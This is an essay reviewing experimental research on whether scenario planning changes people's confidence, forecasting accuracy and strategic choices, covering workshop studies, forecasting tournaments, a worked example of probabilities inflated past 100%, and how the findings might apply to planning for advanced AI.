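Managers who expect one future are often too confident in it. Planners hope that scenarios, which describe other futures in detail, will give these managers reasons to doubt it. Schoemaker tested this idea in *Multiple scenario development* (1993). MBA students estimated figures, such as market share, that mattered to a strategic issue they had chosen, and gave a range around each estimate. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less sure.

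Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by setting one bias against another. People tend to overestimate the probability of detailed stories, violating the conjunction rule, and this can offset their overconfidence in the future they already expect.

A wider range isn't always better. Suppose an official is 90% sure that AI will replace between 20,000 and 40,000 jobs in a region by 2030, and widens the range to between 10,000 and 80,000 after a workshop. If the official's earlier ranges contained the right answer only half the time, the change is probably an improvement. If they contained it 90% of the time, the new range is needlessly vague. There was also no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the questions for longer.

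Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite of Schoemaker's result in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who used scenarios became more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues think the results may differ because only Kuhn and Sniezek's study had a control group, or because Schoemaker's MBA students knew more about their questions. Derbyshire and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Schoemaker's and could not reproduce his result.

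### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, where company executives, government planners and other experts judged possible investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. In the first two, experts said before the workshop whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group discussed its scenario and rated the investments in it, and then the experts answered the original questions again. Everyone then heard about the other scenarios and answered the questions a third time.

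Using several scenarios did not change the experts' overall confidence. At a port, they changed 198 of 285 judgements, but their average confidence was 81% both before and after. At a state transport department, they changed 55% of 343 judgements, and their overall confidence again did not shift significantly.

Working with a single scenario did shift the experts' judgements towards investments that suited it. At the port, 47% of all changes in judgement favoured the investment in question. The share was 63% where a group had rated the investment useful in its scenario and 31% where it had rated the investment wasteful. The questions were about the next 30 years in general, so the experts seem to have given extra weight to whichever scenario they received. An official who read only Take-Off might come to favour emergency powers for the same reason.

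There was no control group because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, and some people would have changed their answers just because they were asked twice. Asking twice wouldn't explain why the changes followed the scenario. But the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so an expert who was already starting to favour a project could have affected both the votes and the changes in answers.

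Experts who began with the highest level of confidence changed only a little over 36% of their judgements after using one scenario, compared with 71% among all experts at the port and 56% at the state department. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because someone who is already certain can't become more certain. Even so, a single workshop using questions based on the futures cone seems least likely to change the minds of people with firm views about AI.

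In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from the least flexible, carrying out specific projects, to the most flexible, setting aside money without naming any projects. Support for the least flexible fell from 65% to 50%, and support for the two most flexible rose from 20% to 34%. This is encouraging for adaptive plans, but participants could see from the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible, and at a workshop about uncertainty they could easily guess which answer seemed wise.

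### How stories inflate probabilities

Imagining more futures can also make people's estimates worse. Philip Tetlock examined this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book about how well experts forecast. He tried a technique used by consultants, who ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures and write full stories about what could lead to each (quoted in Econlib, 2006). Tetlock had found that open-minded experts usually forecast better than those committed to one big theory, but open-mindedness carried a risk with this technique. According to CXO Advisory's summary of the book, people can become confused and give alternatives probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

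People make this mistake partly because of the unpacking effect, the tendency to judge something more likely after breaking it down into the ways it could happen. Each way brings its own reasons to mind, and people don't lower their other estimates to compensate. In the fault-tree experiments, people did the reverse and gave too little weight to unlisted causes.

The table shows how this might happen to a team considering whether AI will automate most AI research by 2030.

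| Outcome | First estimate | Estimates after writing stories | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates most AI research | 30% | Steady improvement 25%, a new training method 20%, a secret government project 15% | 60% |
| It does not | 70% | AI keeps failing at some tasks 30%, chips run short 20%, war 15%, a treaty 15% | 80% |
| Total | 100% | | 140% |

The team could divide every figure by 1.4 to bring the total back to 100%. The chance of automation would then be 43%, well above the original 30%, even though nobody had learned a new fact. The higher figure could still be better, because the team may have forgotten about government projects when it made its first estimate and remembered them while writing the story. The team can tell from the 140% total that its estimates conflict, but not which ones are wrong.

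As with wild cards, the team can write down its estimate before anyone tells a story. Anyone who later wants to raise the estimate should name a route the team had overlooked and explain why it adds to the total. A vivid account of a route the team had already considered isn't enough reason to raise it.

Schoemaker therefore hoped to use the same tendency that worried Tetlock. Giving a neglected future more weight helps if people had given it too little, but an ordinary workshop includes no check on whether they have given it too much.

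### Scenario training and forecasting accuracy

Testing whether thinking in scenarios makes people more accurate requires comparing their forecasts with what happened. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) made this comparison in a two-year contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the first year they randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also varied whether people worked alone, worked alone but saw others' forecasts, or worked in teams.

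Both kinds of training took about 45 minutes. In scenario training, people learned to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. In probability training, they learned to start from the frequency of similar events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

The table gives average Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower is better. On this version of the score, someone who always answered 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

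| Forecasters | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Working alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Over the whole first year, scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training, but probability training improved it more. The researchers kept only the most effective approaches for the second year, so they dropped scenario training.

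This is better evidence than most of the workshop studies because it comes from a large sample with random assignment, but it tests a short lesson, not scenario planning as governments practise it. The lesson also included a warning against incoherent scenarios and probabilities that add up to more than 100%, which many workshops probably leave out. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so the result is weak evidence about judgements of futures ten years away.

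### Choosing and changing strategies

Scenarios might help people choose a better plan even if their forecasts don't improve. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. An official with this bias might approve a plan when told that 90% of staff will keep their jobs, but reject the same plan when told that 10% will lose them. The researchers randomly assigned students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. Scenario planning reduced the bias and had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools.

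The students rated the quality of their own decisions, though, so their ratings may partly reflect how much they enjoyed the process. Derbyshire and colleagues add that management students may not represent executives, and that the task may have lacked the many connected problems of real planning.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts directly. Participants used a computer tool that presented uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts, then recommended a strategy for managing a fishery. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but people with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. People planning for advanced AI usually want this effect, unless their scenarios exaggerate the dangers.

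Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, tested whether scenarios help people abandon a plan that no longer works, using a business game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. The leaders of an AI company that has grown rich by training ever larger models may therefore be hard to persuade that this approach could stop working.

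The game was built so that switching strategies was the right decision. Real managers sometimes do better by keeping their strategy through a bad year, so an exercise that made them more willing to switch would also cause some mistakes.

### From the workshop to the organisation

None of these experiments shows whether organisations that use scenarios do better. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits. But successful companies may have more time and money for planning. A fair trial inside one company would also be difficult, because managers who attended a workshop would talk to those who hadn't.

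Even well-crafted scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of the right people or have no firm place in the organisation, according to a European Environment Agency technical report that reviewed 52 pieces of research. Wack had similar trouble at Shell.

*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and concludes that interviews beforehand can help show whether an organisation is ready to listen. It links failure to strategic inertia, in which people defend a failing strategy, put off a hard choice or leave it to someone else.

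### How far the results apply to AI

AI planners mostly look two to ten years ahead, between the tournament's few months and the transport experts' 30 years. The transport experts also had decades of experience with roads and ports to check a vivid story against. AI planners have less to check one against because nobody has experience of transformative AI, so the unpacking effect could be stronger.

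Direct evidence from AI exercises is limited. Avin thinks workshops, scenarios and role-plays are perhaps the most promising tools for exploring AI futures, as long as they are realistic and draw on data from several fields. That view led to the game Intelligence Rising. The facilitators' account of 43 games describes what players did, and the report on the Ottawa workshop describes what participants concluded. Neither compares the people who took part with similar people who didn't, so they can't show that anyone's judgement improved.

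AI workshops may be especially easy to bias. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which researchers gave managers, executives and postgraduates real but one-sided views of the business world. These views greatly changed how participants saw the future and which scenarios they developed. An AI workshop that opens with a company's product demonstration may produce different scenarios from one that opens with the attack on Hugging Face. Organisers could test this by giving two groups different opening material and comparing the results.

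Language models can now draft scenarios in minutes. *Polyscene* cites research showing that their stories read smoothly but often contradict themselves, and that invented facts make them less credible. A fluent story may be more persuasive than it deserves, so a team should check it for consistency before estimating its probability. More encouragingly, *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) reports research in which people forecast 23% more accurately with help from a language model. That doesn't show that a model's scenarios would help anyone plan, and the models have improved a great deal since.

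### How scenario planning could fail

Many planners would object to judging scenarios by accuracy at all. Pérez-Ortiz argues that responsible foresight aims to help society make responsible choices today rather than to predict accurately. The objection has some force, since a fire drill is worthwhile even if the building never burns down, and Shell's scenarios were useful even though they got the timing wrong.

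Scenario planners should accept a test like the one for evacuation drills. A safety officer can time how long people take to leave the building, and a drill that makes no difference has failed. Without a similar test, planners can count every result as a success. If a scenario comes true, they can claim foresight. If it doesn't, they can say it broadened people's thinking, and if nobody acts on it, they can say the organisation was too rigid to listen. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls the field's many success stories extremely weak evidence and recommends studying failures carefully. Rigidity is a fair explanation for a failure only if researchers predicted that failure from interviews held before the workshop.

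Derbyshire and colleagues think researchers shouldn't expect identical results, because groups and organisations differ. They add that a real effect should still appear more often than not, which means these differences can't excuse every disappointing experiment. Schoemaker's claim that scenarios make people less confident hasn't met that standard so far. One experiment found the opposite, the transport workshops found no overall change, and Derbyshire and colleagues' own experiment didn't reproduce the effect.

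A government could run a stronger test by randomly assigning half its benefits offices to a scenario workshop and the other half to an equal amount of training in forecasting and probability. Six months later, it could tell every office that its AI supplier had withdrawn the system overnight. Assessors who didn't know which training an office had received would judge whether it could keep paying claims.

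The trial would have to be large. Suppose 50% of offices with forecasting training coped, compared with 60% of those with scenario training. With 40 offices in each group, this gap could easily arise by chance. The government would need nearly 400 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. It could more easily assign individual officials at random, but it would learn about their judgement, not whether their offices were better prepared.

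Supporters and critics should agree beforehand on what would count as failure. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose something similar for disputes about long-range forecasting. Rival schools would negotiate bets on the questions that divide them, and scorecards would encourage each side to honour the result. In the benefits trial, supporters might concede that the workshop had failed if offices with scenario training coped no better than those without it.

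Planners can test a scenario set as well as the workshop. They could count the surprises that would have changed a decision but that no scenario allowed for, then do the same for a set colleagues wrote in an afternoon. The two sets would need to be the same size and equally specific, since a large or vague enough set would allow for almost anything. If the quick set missed no more of these surprises over several years, the department would have good reason to stop using the slower method.
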